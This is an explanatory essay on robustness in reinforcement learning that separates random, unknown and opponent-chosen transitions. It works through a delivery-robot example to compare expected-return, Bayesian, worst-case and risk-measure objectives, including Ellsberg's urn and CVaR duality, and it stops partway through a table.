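# Random, unknown and opponent-chosen transitions as separate robustness targets in reinforcement learning

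## Three reasons a transition can be uncertain

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns from rewards which actions to take. Each action leads to a new situation, and the agent usually can't be sure which one. This can be because the world is random, because the agent's model of the world is wrong or based on too little data, or because an opponent chooses what happens. Researchers use the word "robust" for behaviour that holds up under any one of these kinds of uncertainty. But behaviour that copes well with one kind can fail badly under another, so it matters which kind a robustness claim is about.

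### One robot, two paths

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, define it by a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions and a transition kernel, which is a function that gives the probability of each next state for each pair of state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each such pair.

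A delivery robot has to get from a depot to a customer's door. The short path crosses ice and takes 2 minutes; the long path is dry and takes 6. The customer pays 10 in advance, each minute costs 1, and a fall on the ice costs 15 in repairs, after which the robot still arrives. If the robot slips on one icy crossing in five, the transition kernel for the short path gives a probability of 0.8 to reaching the door without falling and 0.2 to a fall. On the long path, the robot reaches the door with certainty.

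A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest kind, the action depends only on the current state and is always the same in that state, while more general policies may use the whole history or choose at random. The return is the sum of the rewards, G = Σₜ γᵗrₜ, where the discount factor γ (at most 1) shrinks later rewards. With γ = 1, the icy path returns 8 if the robot stays upright and −7 if it falls, so its expected return is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−7) = 5. The dry path returns 4. A robot that maximises expected return should therefore take the icy path, and should switch to the dry one only if the chance of a slip exceeds 4/15, or about 27%.

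Now keep the paths and the rewards, and change only the reason the robot slips.

Suppose first that gusts of wind knock the robot over, independently, on one crossing in five, and that the robot knows this figure exactly. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that each outcome is random even when the transition kernel is known. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) makes the same point about MDPs in general, that the result of any single run is uncertain even with perfect knowledge of the model.

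Suppose instead that there is no wind and nobody has measured the friction of the ice. The wheels either grip every time or slip every time, and the engineers put the chance that they slip every time at one in five. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that the engineers don't know which kernel is the true one. The one-in-five figure now describes their beliefs, and they may have no good basis for it. Badings and colleagues give the example of a car whose mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg. They argue that without information about which masses are more likely, there is no justification for assigning any probabilities to the car's behaviour.

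Finally, suppose a person pushes the robot over. If a passer-by stumbles into it on one crossing in five, the robot faces the same problem as with the wind. The dynamics are adversarial when an opponent wants the robot's return to be low and chooses transitions to lower it. The matching model is a stochastic game, an MDP with a second player whose choices also affect the next state. In a small example from Badings and colleagues, the second player can keep the agent from its goal forever by always choosing the same action in one state.

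| | Gusts (aleatoric) | Unmeasured friction (epistemic) | Person who pushes (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what selects the transition? | Chance, with known probabilities | The true kernel, which the robot does not know | An opponent |
| When? | Afresh at every crossing | Once, before the first crossing | At every crossing, before or after the robot commits to a path |
| Knowing what? | Nothing about the robot | Nothing about the robot | The robot's policy, and perhaps its latest action |
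| Are repeat visits correlated? | No | Yes | If the opponent wants them to be |
| Does more data shrink the uncertainty? | No | Yes, if the data come from the ice | Data reveal past habits, which the opponent can change |
| Does the agent gain by randomising? | No | Sometimes, if it must cope with every candidate kernel or has no memory | Yes, if the opponent must commit first |

Each column calls for its own objective: expected return, return averaged over beliefs about the kernel, or worst-case return.

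The difference in the correlation row appears only over repeated crossings. On a single crossing, gusts and unknown friction both give a 20% chance of a fall. Over ten crossings the expected number of falls is two in both cases, but the probability of no falls is 0.8¹⁰, about 11%, under gusts and 80% under unknown friction. The probability of ten falls in a row is about one in ten million under gusts and one in five under unknown friction. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warned structural engineers that epistemic uncertainty makes random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who misjudges the character of the uncertainty may miss this dependence. The dependence also changes what the robot should do after a fall. If slippery ice caused the fall, the robot should take the dry path from then on, but if a gust caused it, the robot should go straight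 back to the ice. These differences assume a static kernel, one that stays the same for the whole run. If the friction were redrawn independently at every crossing (a resampled kernel), the falls would be as uncorrelated as under gusts.

Choosing a path at random can help against an opponent who can't see the choice in time to respond. Suppose the person can stand on either path, but only one at a time, and every push causes a fall that lowers the return by 15. If the robot always takes the short path, the person waits on the ice and the return is −7. If it always takes the long path, the return is −11. Tossing a fair coin gives an average return of −1.5 wherever the person stands. But if the person can see which path the robot takes and get there in time, the coin toss averages −9, which is worse than always taking the short path. Against wind alone, the coin toss averages 4.5, because the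 short path returns 5 and the long path 4.

The answer is less simple when the transition kernel is unknown. Badings and colleagues describe an agent that is in one of two environments but cannot tell which. The right action in one environment is wrong in the other, but the agent can reach its goal in either by choosing actions at random or by remembering what it has already tried.

Corrupted observations are a separate problem from uncertain transitions. *TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) explains that sensor noise gives a robot a wrong estimate of its state but leaves the true transition kernel unchanged, while a shift in friction or mass changes the kernel itself.

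### Ignorance about chance

A transition is rarely uncertain for only one of these reasons. On real ice the wheels sometimes slip, and nobody knows exactly how often. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) illustrates the mixture with a biased coin. As the flips accumulate, the estimated probability of heads approaches the true value, but each flip remains as random as before.

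Suppose the robot's chance of slipping is the same on every crossing and is equally likely to be 5% or 35%. The average is still 20%. The chance of ten clean crossings is now 31%, between the figures for pure gusts and pure friction, and one fall raises the probability of a fall on the next crossing from 20% to 31%. Each crossing tells the robot more about its chance of slipping, but it will still fall occasionally even once it knows that chance exactly.

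Structural engineers face the same mixture when they estimate wind loads from historical records. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe this as "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality". In their worked example, a structure's strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the load on it averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed, the load exceeds the strength with probability 0.27%. That figure assumes that the averages and standard deviations are right. If the average load is 25 instead, the probability rises to about 1%. So the analyst has a range of failure probabilities, one for each setting of the unknown parameters, and Li and colleagues recommend keeping the randomness separate from the uncertainty about the parameters. An engineer can bound the failure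 probabilities with an interval, or weight them with a Bayesian prior and update the weights as data arrive.

The uncertain MDP is reinforcement learning's counterpart to the interval. Badings and colleagues define it as an MDP in which a set of distributions replaces each probability distribution in the transition kernel. The uncertainty set is the collection of possible kernels. In their example, an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest possible probability for the first state is 0.6, because the second state's probability is at most 0.4.

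This model can be read in two ways. If one true MDP lies somewhere in the set, the set represents ignorance, and data can shrink it. Badings and colleagues point out that the same model is also a stochastic game, in which an adversary picks the distribution at each state. The intervals alone do not show which reading applies, but the difference matters because learning the friction of the ice does not protect a robot against a person who changes tactics.

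### Too little data, or the wrong simulator

Planners often start from a nominal model, a single kernel estimated from data or simulated. This model can be wrong because there is too little data. If the robot has slipped on 4 of 20 crossings, the natural estimate is 20%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the dry path may well be the better choice. After 400 slips in 2,000 crossings, the standard error is below 1 point, which is enough to settle which path is better.

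The samples must come from the region where the transitions are unknown. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a two-region example. All the training data come from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, every label equals a hidden bit that has no effect in region 0. The bit can be learned from a single observation in region 1, but never from data in region 0. Likewise, a robot that always takes the dry path learns nothing about the ice. Young also shows that when a small share of the data comes from region 1, the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. If one delivery in a thousand crosses the ice, the robot will need roughly a thousand deliveries to learn much about it.

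Simulator error is harder to fix. Suppose the engineers' simulator represents the path's friction as one constant, while the real ice grips well in the morning and turns slick when meltwater covers it at noon. Ten thousand more crossings will give a precise estimate of the best constant, but the simulator will still be wrong because the true kernel lies outside every model the engineers have considered. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats such doubts about the model class as a third kind of uncertainty, which it calls ontological. Here they count as epistemic because they too concern which kernel is true, although more samples alone do not remove them.

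An experiment in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) shows how easily simulator error can be mistaken for randomness. It used a two-class classification problem with a curved boundary and known true probabilities. A neural network that could represent the curve approached the true probabilities as the training data grew. A logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary, settled at a distance from them and stayed less certain than they warranted. Neural networks with only one or two hidden units had the same defect, even with 20,000 training examples. An analyst who assumed that any uncertainty more data can't remove must be random would have attributed the excess to noise, but it vanished when the researchers widened the network. This toy problem had no actions or dynamics, so it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a robot simulator,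 but the same mistake is possible there. Engineers whose robot keeps falling 20% of the time may blame the wind when a simulator that included a clock would have predicted most of the falls.

Agreement among models is also weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty is low. Practitioners often train several networks and use their disagreement to measure this uncertainty, but Young proves that under some training regimes the disagreement shrinks to zero while the uncertainty stays the same.

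### Is the border real?

The distinction between chance and ignorance can seem subjective if a better simulator can make noise predictable. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen raised this objection in 2009. On their account, a modeller calls an uncertainty epistemic on seeing a way to reduce it with more data or a finer model, and aleatory otherwise. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to the coin toss, which someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict better than chance.

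*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof and colleagues, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) collects definitions that contradict one another. In one of its examples, which is in effect the unmeasured ice, a learner has narrowed the possibilities down to a probability of 0 or a probability of 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum (given even odds) if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but near its minimum if it means the number of models remaining. The paper also reports that Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods that estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. In every method the two estimates rose and fell together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the confusion to researchers caring about more distinct quantities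 than two words can express.

The correlations count against the estimators much more than against the distinction, since two poor estimators can agree even when the quantities they are meant to measure differ. The conflict between definitions is more serious, and Young proves that part of it is unavoidable. No classification can both equate epistemic uncertainty with the usual information-theoretic measure and define it as whatever disappears with more training data, because the two definitions disagree in the two-region example.

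Sale and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Alamri and colleagues, have a good reply in defence of the distinction, but they concede that the split is relative to a stated modelling setup. They attribute its alleged failures to particular formalisms. Alamri and colleagues largely agree, saying that an uncertainty is reducible only with respect to some named resource, such as data or a richer model class. For an agent in an MDP, one has to specify what the state includes, what data the agent has or can get, and in what order choices and information arrive.

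Suppose that gusts blow on a quarter of days, that the robot falls on 80% of its crossings on those days, and that it never falls on calm ones. Without a wind gauge, the robot faces a 20% risk of falling that no number of crossings will reduce, and its best expected return is 5. With a gauge that it reads at the depot, it can take the ice on calm days and the dry path on gusty ones, which raises its expected return to 7. If the reading arrives only when the robot is already on the ice, its expected return stays at 5. In each of these setups, it is definite what is random and what is unknown. The reply does give up the idea that randomness belongs to the wind itself, but the robot doesn't need that idea to choose a path. Li and colleagues would presumably resist giving it up, since they call aleatory uncertainty a property of the structure under study.

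*It's all in your head* (2026) takes the more radical view that there is only one kind of uncertainty. Following the statistician Bruno de Finetti, it argues that every probability expresses a rational degree of belief, whatever the cause of the uncertainty. But de Finetti's own representation theorem preserves the difference between random and unknown transitions. It shows that if someone's beliefs about a long series of events don't depend on the order of the events, those beliefs have the same form as beliefs about a fixed but unknown chance. Someone who thinks only in degrees of belief will therefore still bet differently on ten crossings in gusts and ten crossings on unmeasured ice.

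The dispute hardly affects adversarial dynamics. The person doing the pushing determines whether a push depends on the robot's policy, and a more detailed model of the ice or the air would not change that.

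## Why expectation, Bayesian and worst-case objectives suit different cases

A planner who knows why a transition is uncertain still has to decide what to maximise. There are good arguments for maximising expected return when transitions are random, return averaged over the planner's beliefs when they are unknown, and worst-case return when an opponent chooses them, but each argument depends on conditions that may not hold.

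### The three formulas

Write E[G | π, P] for the average return of a policy π when the transition kernel is P. If the planner knows P, the problem is

max_π E[G | π, P].

If the planner doesn't know the kernel but has beliefs about it, let b(P) be the probability that P is the true one. After some data have come in, b is a posterior, meaning a prior belief updated by Bayes' rule. The Bayesian objective averages over it:

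max_π Σ_P b(P) · E[G | π, P].

(An integral replaces the sum when there is a continuous range of kernels.) If the planner has only an uncertainty set U, or faces an opponent who can use any strategy σ, the objective is a maximum of minimums:

max_π min_{P∈U} E[G | π, P], or max_π min_σ E[G | π, σ].

Suppose the delivery robot's chance of slipping on the ice is either 5% or 35%. The icy path has an expected return of 7.25 in the first case and 2.75 in the second, while the dry path returns 4. A planner that gives the two chances equal weight values the icy path at 5 and takes it. A worst-case planner values it at 2.75 and takes the dry path.

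*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) writes the objectives for known and unknown kernels as one formula, max_π ρ(E[G | π, P]). Here G is the return, the kernel P is random, and ρ is a risk measure, which turns a random quantity into one number. The formula gives the Bayesian objective if ρ is the mean, and the worst-case objective if ρ is the lowest possible value. If only one kernel is possible, both reduce to ordinary expected return.

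In the formula, ρ applies only to uncertainty about the kernel, so worst-case planning over kernels still averages over chance outcomes. If the chance of slipping is between 15% and 25%, the lowest expected return on the ice is 4.25. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore takes the ice, and it may fall on up to one crossing in four. Rigter describes this kind of planning as averse to epistemic uncertainty and neutral towards aleatoric uncertainty. The "worst-case return" of 4.25 is an average, so a single delivery can still go badly.

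### Luck that averages out, and luck that doesn't

The simplest argument for expected return is that luck evens out over many runs. In gusts, one icy crossing returns 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Over 1,000 independent crossings, the standard deviation of the average return is about 0.19, so the average return on the ice will almost certainly be higher than the dry path's 4.

This argument holds only if the runs are independent. If the wheels either always grip or always slip, a robot that crosses 1,000 times regardless of the results will average either 8 or −7, never close to 5. The same is true of the average across a fleet of identical robots on the same ice.

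A second argument for maximising expectation covers one-off decisions. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. But this supports maximising expected return only if utility rises in proportion to return.

Expected return is often a poor objective for a decision made only once. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but badly harms a few. A patient who has the treatment once gets only one of these outcomes, and may reasonably prefer a milder treatment with a lower average benefit. Ruin is a more extreme case, because the average can then be a poor guide even when the decision is repeated. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a bet that doubles the stake with probability 0.6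 and otherwise loses it. After ten rounds, the gambler's expected wealth is about six times the starting sum, but the chance of having any money left is 0.6%.

The standard reply is that a dislike of risk belongs in the utility function. A gambler whose utility is the logarithm of wealth never stakes everything, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. In this game, such a gambler stakes a fifth of their money each time. If losses matter three times as much to the robot's owner as gains, the icy path is worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 21 = 2.2, which is less than the dry path's 4. The owner could instead use a risk measure such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a given worst fraction of outcomes. For the worst fifth, CVaR is −7 on the icy path and 4 on the dry path.

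I think this reply succeeds, but it defends taking expectations by giving up the assumption that the reward function, as written, expresses what the owner wants. It also means that a robot can have good reason to be cautious even when it knows the transition kernel exactly and has no opponent.

### Planning to learn

When the kernel is unknown but stays the same, an agent can learn about it, and a good plan takes this into account. A Bayes-adaptive MDP does so by making the history h, the record of all states and actions so far, part of the state. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, give its transition formula, which for a finite set of kernels is

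T⁺((s, h), a, (s′, has′)) = Σ_P P(s′ | s, a) · b(P | h).

The history has′ is h followed by the latest action a and state s′. The formula averages the kernels' predictions, weighting each by the current belief in that kernel. By Bayes' rule, the weight b(P | h) is proportional to the prior b(P) times the probability of the history under P.

Suppose the wheels either always grip the ice or always slip on it, and the engineers put the chance that they grip at 60%. For a single delivery, crossing the ice is worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 7 = 2 on average, less than the dry path's 4, so the robot should take the dry path. With ten deliveries, it should try the ice once. If the wheels grip, it can use the ice every time and collect 80. If they slip, it loses 7, takes the dry path for the other nine deliveries and ends with 29. The expected total is 59.6, compared with 40 for taking the dry path every time.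 A planner using a nominal model, in which each crossing has an independent 40% chance of slipping, would value every crossing at 2 and never try the ice.

More generally, with n deliveries left and a probability p that the ice grips, one trial is worthwhile if p is greater than 11/(4n + 11). The threshold is 73% for one delivery, 22% for ten and under 3% for a hundred. The planner needs no curiosity bonus, because the returns of later deliveries already include the benefit of learning.

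In real problems, one trial rarely resolves the uncertainty. Rigter and colleagues describe a taxi service that doesn't know at the start of each day which roads are busy. Its navigation system can learn this as the day goes on, but traffic lights still cause random delays. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so their algorithm searches only the more promising ones.

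A bad prior can do lasting damage. If the ice grips but the engineers put the chance of this at 10%, a robot with ten deliveries to make will never try it. It will lose 4 on every delivery and collect no evidence that the prior was wrong. The opposite mistake does less harm here, because a robot that is too confident in the ice falls once, ends up 11 worse off and learns that the ice is slippery.

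Learning doesn't help if the prior leaves out the true value. Suppose the engineers consider only slip chances of 5% and 15%, and the real figure is 60%. After many falls, the robot becomes almost certain that the figure is 15%. It keeps crossing, expecting 5.75 each time but averaging −1.

### An urn with no trusted prior

A Bayesian can answer that the engineers should have chosen a better prior, but they may have no basis for choosing one, and many people in that position don't behave as if they had a prior. The best-known example is a bet on an urn described by the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. The urn holds 90 balls, 30 red and 60 black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player draws one ball and wins $100 if it is a winning colour.

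| Winning colours | Winning balls out of 90 | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | $33 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | $67 |

Many people prefer to bet on red rather than on black, and on "black or yellow" rather than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second, since yellow wins in both bets, implies the reverse. The choices violate the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that an outcome two options share should not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that such choices are deliberate and orderly, and that many reasonable people do not want to change them.

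In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler supplied a theory that permits these choices. In their maxmin expected utility, a person has a set C of probability distributions and values a bet f at

V(f) = min_{Q∈C} E_Q[u(f)],

where u is a utility function. If C contains every possible mix of black and yellow, the values are those in the table's last column (taking utility to be proportional to money), and they match both of the common choices. If C contains a single distribution, the theory reduces to ordinary expected utility.

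Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from axioms, two of which distinguish it from the standard theory. The usual independence axiom requires that a preference between two bets survive when both are mixed with any third bet, but they require this only when the third bet has a constant value. They also assume uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between two bets, a mixture of them must be at least as good. In the urn example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth $0. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a one-in-three chance of winning, regardless of the mix of black and yellow balls, so the coin toss is worth $33.

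For a planner, E_Q[u(f)] corresponds to the expected return under one kernel, and C to the uncertainty set. The theory thus gives worst-case planning a foundation that doesn't assume an opponent. But it doesn't specify which kernels belong in the set, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

### Changing plans and refusing information

Bayesians object that these preferences cause problems when information arrives in stages. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) develops the objection with an urn in the same proportions. Suppose a player wins on yellow and may also choose red or black as a second winning colour. Before the draw, the player prefers black, because "black or yellow" is worth $67 and "red or yellow" only $33.

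Now suppose the player learns that the ball is not yellow before naming the second colour. Updating every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule puts the probability of red between 1/3 and 1, and that of black between 0 and 2/3. Red is now worth $33 and black $0, so the player switches to red. This is called dynamic inconsistency, because the player abandons a plan after learning something the plan already allowed for.

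The switch can cost the player money. Suppose the player can bet on "red or yellow" for free, or pay $1 for the right to name the second colour later. A player who doesn't foresee the switch will pay the dollar, intending to name black, but then name red. They end up a dollar worse off than with the free bet, whichever ball is drawn. A player who foresees the switch would pay up to $33 to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow. A Bayesian acting alone would never pay to avoid information, because they can always ignore it.

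Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that the second player dislikes hearing about the ball because the player's later preferences will then control the choice, not because of an aversion to information itself. In one of his examples, the information would benefit a player who could commit to a plan, but a player who can't commit gains nothing from it. On his account, a theory that accommodates Ellsberg's choices must give up a fully general treatment of ambiguity, dynamic consistency, or consequentialism (the principle that only what can still happen should matter to a choice).

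This reply is stronger for robots than for people. Engineers can compute a complete policy before deployment, including what to do after each observation, and have the robot follow it, a commitment the player lacks. But the problem returns if the robot recalculates its worst case after every observation, and testing only the original plan won't cover what such a robot does.

### What rectangularity costs

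Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, avoid the inconsistency by restricting the set of distributions. They call a set rectangular if combining one member's probabilities for the next piece of news with other members' probabilities for what follows always gives a distribution in the set. They prove that maxmin preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular and the planner updates each member by Bayes' rule. The planner can then work backwards one step at a time, taking the worst case at each step.

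The set for Ellsberg's urn is not rectangular if the player first learns whether the ball is yellow. In the distribution with no black balls, the probability of "not yellow" is 1/3. In the distribution with no yellow balls, the probability of red given "not yellow" is also 1/3. Multiplying these probabilities from two different distributions gives red a probability of 1/9, even though the player knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. In the smallest rectangular set containing the original, the probability of red ranges from 1/9 to 1. "Black or yellow" is now worth $0 and "red or yellow" is still worth $33. The player's choices are now consistent, but the player prefers "red or yellow", which reverses one of the choices the theory was meant to explain.

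Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this reversal and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings. They think it is natural in others, such as a random walk in which the chance of moving up lies within the same interval at every step. Al-Najjar and Weinstein are more critical. They point out that the original urn set is rectangular if the player first learns whether the ball is red, but not if the player first learns whether it is yellow, and argue that a theory of rational choice should cover both cases. Step-by-step evaluation also has a more general limitation. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) prove that, under a standard monotonicity assumption, it always implies constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which roughly means that a person's dislike of unknown odds can't change as they become better off.

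A rectangular set can allow behaviour that the robot's real environment does not. Suppose again that the ice has a fixed slip chance of either 5% or 35%. The smallest rectangular set containing both possibilities also lets the chance switch between these values from one crossing to the next. (Robust MDPs, in which the planner maximises the lowest expected return over an uncertainty set, often make a similar assumption about separate states.) Updating each distribution separately also never removes the 35% kernel, because even 1,000 crossings without a fall are possible under it. The worst-case robot would therefore always stay on the dry path. To let it learn, the engineers have to discard kernels that fit the data badly, which requires choosing a threshold for poor fit.

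### When someone else chooses

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that Ellsberg's choices reflect a habit of caution carried over from ordinary life, where people who offer bets often know more than those who accept them, or can influence the odds. If the person offering the bet can fill the urn after hearing the player's choice, a bet on black will never win. Caution is a sound response to such an opponent, but nobody is manipulating the urn in the experiments.

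With a real opponent, the case for worst-case planning is much stronger. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the opponent has a reason to find whatever hurts the agent most. Take the person who can stand on either of the robot's paths and push it over. The robot's returns are:

| | Person on the ice | Person on the dry path |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes the ice | −7 | 8 |
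| Robot takes the dry path | 4 | −11 |

The coin toss is the robot's best choice against a competent opponent, averaging −1.5 wherever the person stands. If the robot takes the ice with probability x, it averages 4 − 11x when the person is on the ice and 19x − 11 when the person is on the dry path. The lower of these averages is highest at x = 1/2. The person can hold the robot to an average of −1.5 by standing on the ice with probability 19/30, and cannot do better against a competent robot.

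Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value, provided both players may randomise. Randomising helps because a predictable choice gives the opponent something to exploit. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley extended the result to stochastic games with discounted rewards. The value v(s) of each state solves

v(s) = max_x min_y E[r(s, a, c) + γ v(s′)],

where the agent draws its action a from the distribution x and the opponent draws an action c from y. Each player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state. The formula assumes that the two choose at the same moment.

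Past frequencies can't replace this reasoning. If the person has stood on the ice on 90% of days, the dry path has an expected return of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 11 = 2.5, which looks much better than −1.5. But once the person notices that the robot always takes the dry path, that path's return falls to −11.

In the same example, if the 90% is a fixed habit and the person never notices what the robot does, tossing a coin to get the guarantee wastes 4 on every delivery. Ellsberg made a related complaint in 1956, arguing that minimax play suits a "reluctant duelist" who is forced into a game and wants only to lose as little as possible. The statistician Abraham Wald had by then extended the minimax rule to problems with no opponent. The guarantee still holds in those problems, but nobody is trying to bring about the worst case, so sacrificing performance to protect against it is harder to justify.

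Describing the opponent more accurately is often the better remedy. Suppose the person can come out on only one day in ten, at random. The icy path then returns at least 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 7 = 6.5, wherever the person stands. The dry path returns at most 4, so the worst-case robot takes the icy path every time and doesn't need to flip a coin. But it is hard to know the opponent's limits. Rigter and colleagues note that in robust adversarial reinforcement learning, where a second learner disturbs the environment during training, it is unclear how much power that learner should have.

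Other opponents have aims that only partly conflict with the agent's. A driver approaching a junction may want to go first but doesn't want a crash. A self-driving car that planned for the worst thing the driver could do might never enter the junction. The zero-sum formula is the wrong model here because much of what the car is guarding against would also harm the driver.

### Conditions for each pairing

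The usual pairings are therefore defaults, and a planner should check their conditions before relying on them.

| Objective | Usual case | What has to hold | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Random transitions | The kernel is accurate, and either luck averages out over many independent runs or utility is proportional to return | Use a utility function or a risk measure |
| Bayesian return | An unknown, static kernel | The prior includes a kernel close to the true one and gives it enough weight for the agent to test it | Widen the prior, or use an uncertainty set |
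| Worst case over kernels | An unknown kernel with no trusted prior | The set contains the true kernel and is small enough for the guarantee to be useful | Collect data, or find grounds for a prior |
| Worst case over strategies | A hostile opponent | The opponent wants the return to be low and can act on that, and the model has the order of moves right | Model the opponent's limits or actual aims |

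Some cases fall between these categories. When the kernel is resampled, the agent can learn nothing from past transitions, so the Bayesian objective reduces to expected return under the average kernel. Benyamine and colleagues note that this also makes the problem much easier to compute. An opponent with fixed habits is in effect part of an unknown kernel, and the agent can learn those habits as it would learn the friction of the ice.

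An agent's behaviour alone may not reveal its objective. Three robots might all take the dry path for different reasons: one has an owner who can't accept a fall, another plans for the worst of several possible slip chances, and the third expects an opponent to be waiting on the ice. If engineers then establish that the wheels slip on exactly 20% of crossings, only the second robot, which was unsure of the slip chance, has a reason to switch to the ice.

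## When risk aversion and worst-case planning give the same number

Suppose gusts knock the delivery robot over on one icy crossing in five. A cautious owner judges the icy path by the average return over the worst half of outcomes. That half contains all the falls and some of the clean crossings, and it averages 2. A second owner cares only about the expected return but suspects that the true chance of a fall could be as high as 40%. The lowest expected return on the ice is then 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 7, which is also 2. Both owners send the robot along the dry path, which returns 4.

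For a large family of risk measures, a risk-averse planner who knows the transition kernel computes the same value as a worst-case planner who considers a certain set of kernels. This equality covers a much narrower set of model errors than researchers have suggested by concluding from it that a risk-averse policy is also robust to errors in the model.

### Three risk measures and their duals

Let p(ω) be the probability of outcome ω under the nominal model, and G(ω) the return. CVaR at level α, the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, is also the solution to a worst-case problem:

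CVaR_α(G) = min_q Σ_ω q(ω) G(ω), where 0 ≤ q(ω) ≤ p(ω)/α and the q(ω) sum to 1.

In this dual form, an opponent picks new probabilities q to make the average return as low as possible, but can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. The opponent raises the probability of the worst outcome to its limit, then does the same for the next worst, and stops when the probabilities add up to 1. Only the worst fraction α of outcomes keeps any probability. In the example, α is 0.5, so the chance of a fall doubles from 20% to 40%.

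The entropic risk measure is −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λG)], where a larger λ means more risk aversion. Entropic value at risk (EVaR) at level α is the entropic risk measure plus (log α)/λ, maximized over all λ > 0. Their duals use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q, p) = Σ q(ω) log(q(ω)/p(ω)), which is zero when q equals p and grows as q becomes more different from p. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives all three duals. For one icy crossing, they are as follows.

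| Risk measure | Dual form | Worst slip chance | Value of the icy path |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | Lowest average return with q ≤ p/α | 40% | 2 |
| Entropic risk measure, λ = 0.1 | Lowest sum of average return and KL(q, p)/λ | 53% | 2.7 |
| EVaR, α = 0.5 | Lowest average return with KL(q, p) ≤ −log α | 75% | −3.2 |

CVaR and EVaR put a hard limit on how far the opponent can move from the nominal model. The entropic risk measure instead penalizes the opponent for moving away from that model. In the table, the entropic value is the average return at a slip chance of 53%, about 0.1, plus a penalty of 2.6.

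### From trajectories to kernels

In an MDP, an outcome is a whole trajectory, so these duals change the probabilities of trajectories. To turn the duals into statements about model error, one has to rewrite these changes as changes to the transition kernel.

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, did this for exponential utility, which ranks policies in the same order as the entropic risk measure. He showed that optimising it is equivalent to solving a robust MDP with a Kullback–Leibler penalty for departing from the nominal parameters. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, did the same for CVaR. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities, so they multiply the transition probability at each step t by a factor δₜ. In terms of returns, their result is that CVaR at level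 α equals the lowest expected return over all choices of the factors that satisfy

δ₁ · δ₂ · … · δ_T ≤ 1/α on every trajectory,

and that leave the probabilities at each step summing to 1. They inferred that a planner who optimises CVaR "also guarantees robustness of the policy", and proposed CVaR as a single framework for variable outcomes and modelling errors.

### What a tenfold increase covers

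At level 0.1, the probability of a trajectory can rise at most tenfold. If the increase is spread evenly, each transition on a 10-step trajectory becomes about 26% more likely, because 1.26¹⁰ is about 10. On a 100-step trajectory, each becomes only 2.3% more likely. Chow and colleagues present this shared limit as a merit because it prevents the worst outcome from happening at every step. But if the model is wrong about the friction of the ice, the error affects every step, and the limit allows only a small change at each step of a long trajectory.

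Suppose the robot must commit to the icy path for a fixed number of deliveries. The nominal slip chance is 20% per crossing, but the true chance is a different constant. The table shows how large an error in the nominal chance CVaR at level 0.1 protects against.

| Icy crossings | Highest constant slip chance within the budget | Slip chance at which the expected return falls to the CVaR |
|---|---|---|
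| 10 | 25.2% | 44% |
| 100 | 20.5% | 27% |
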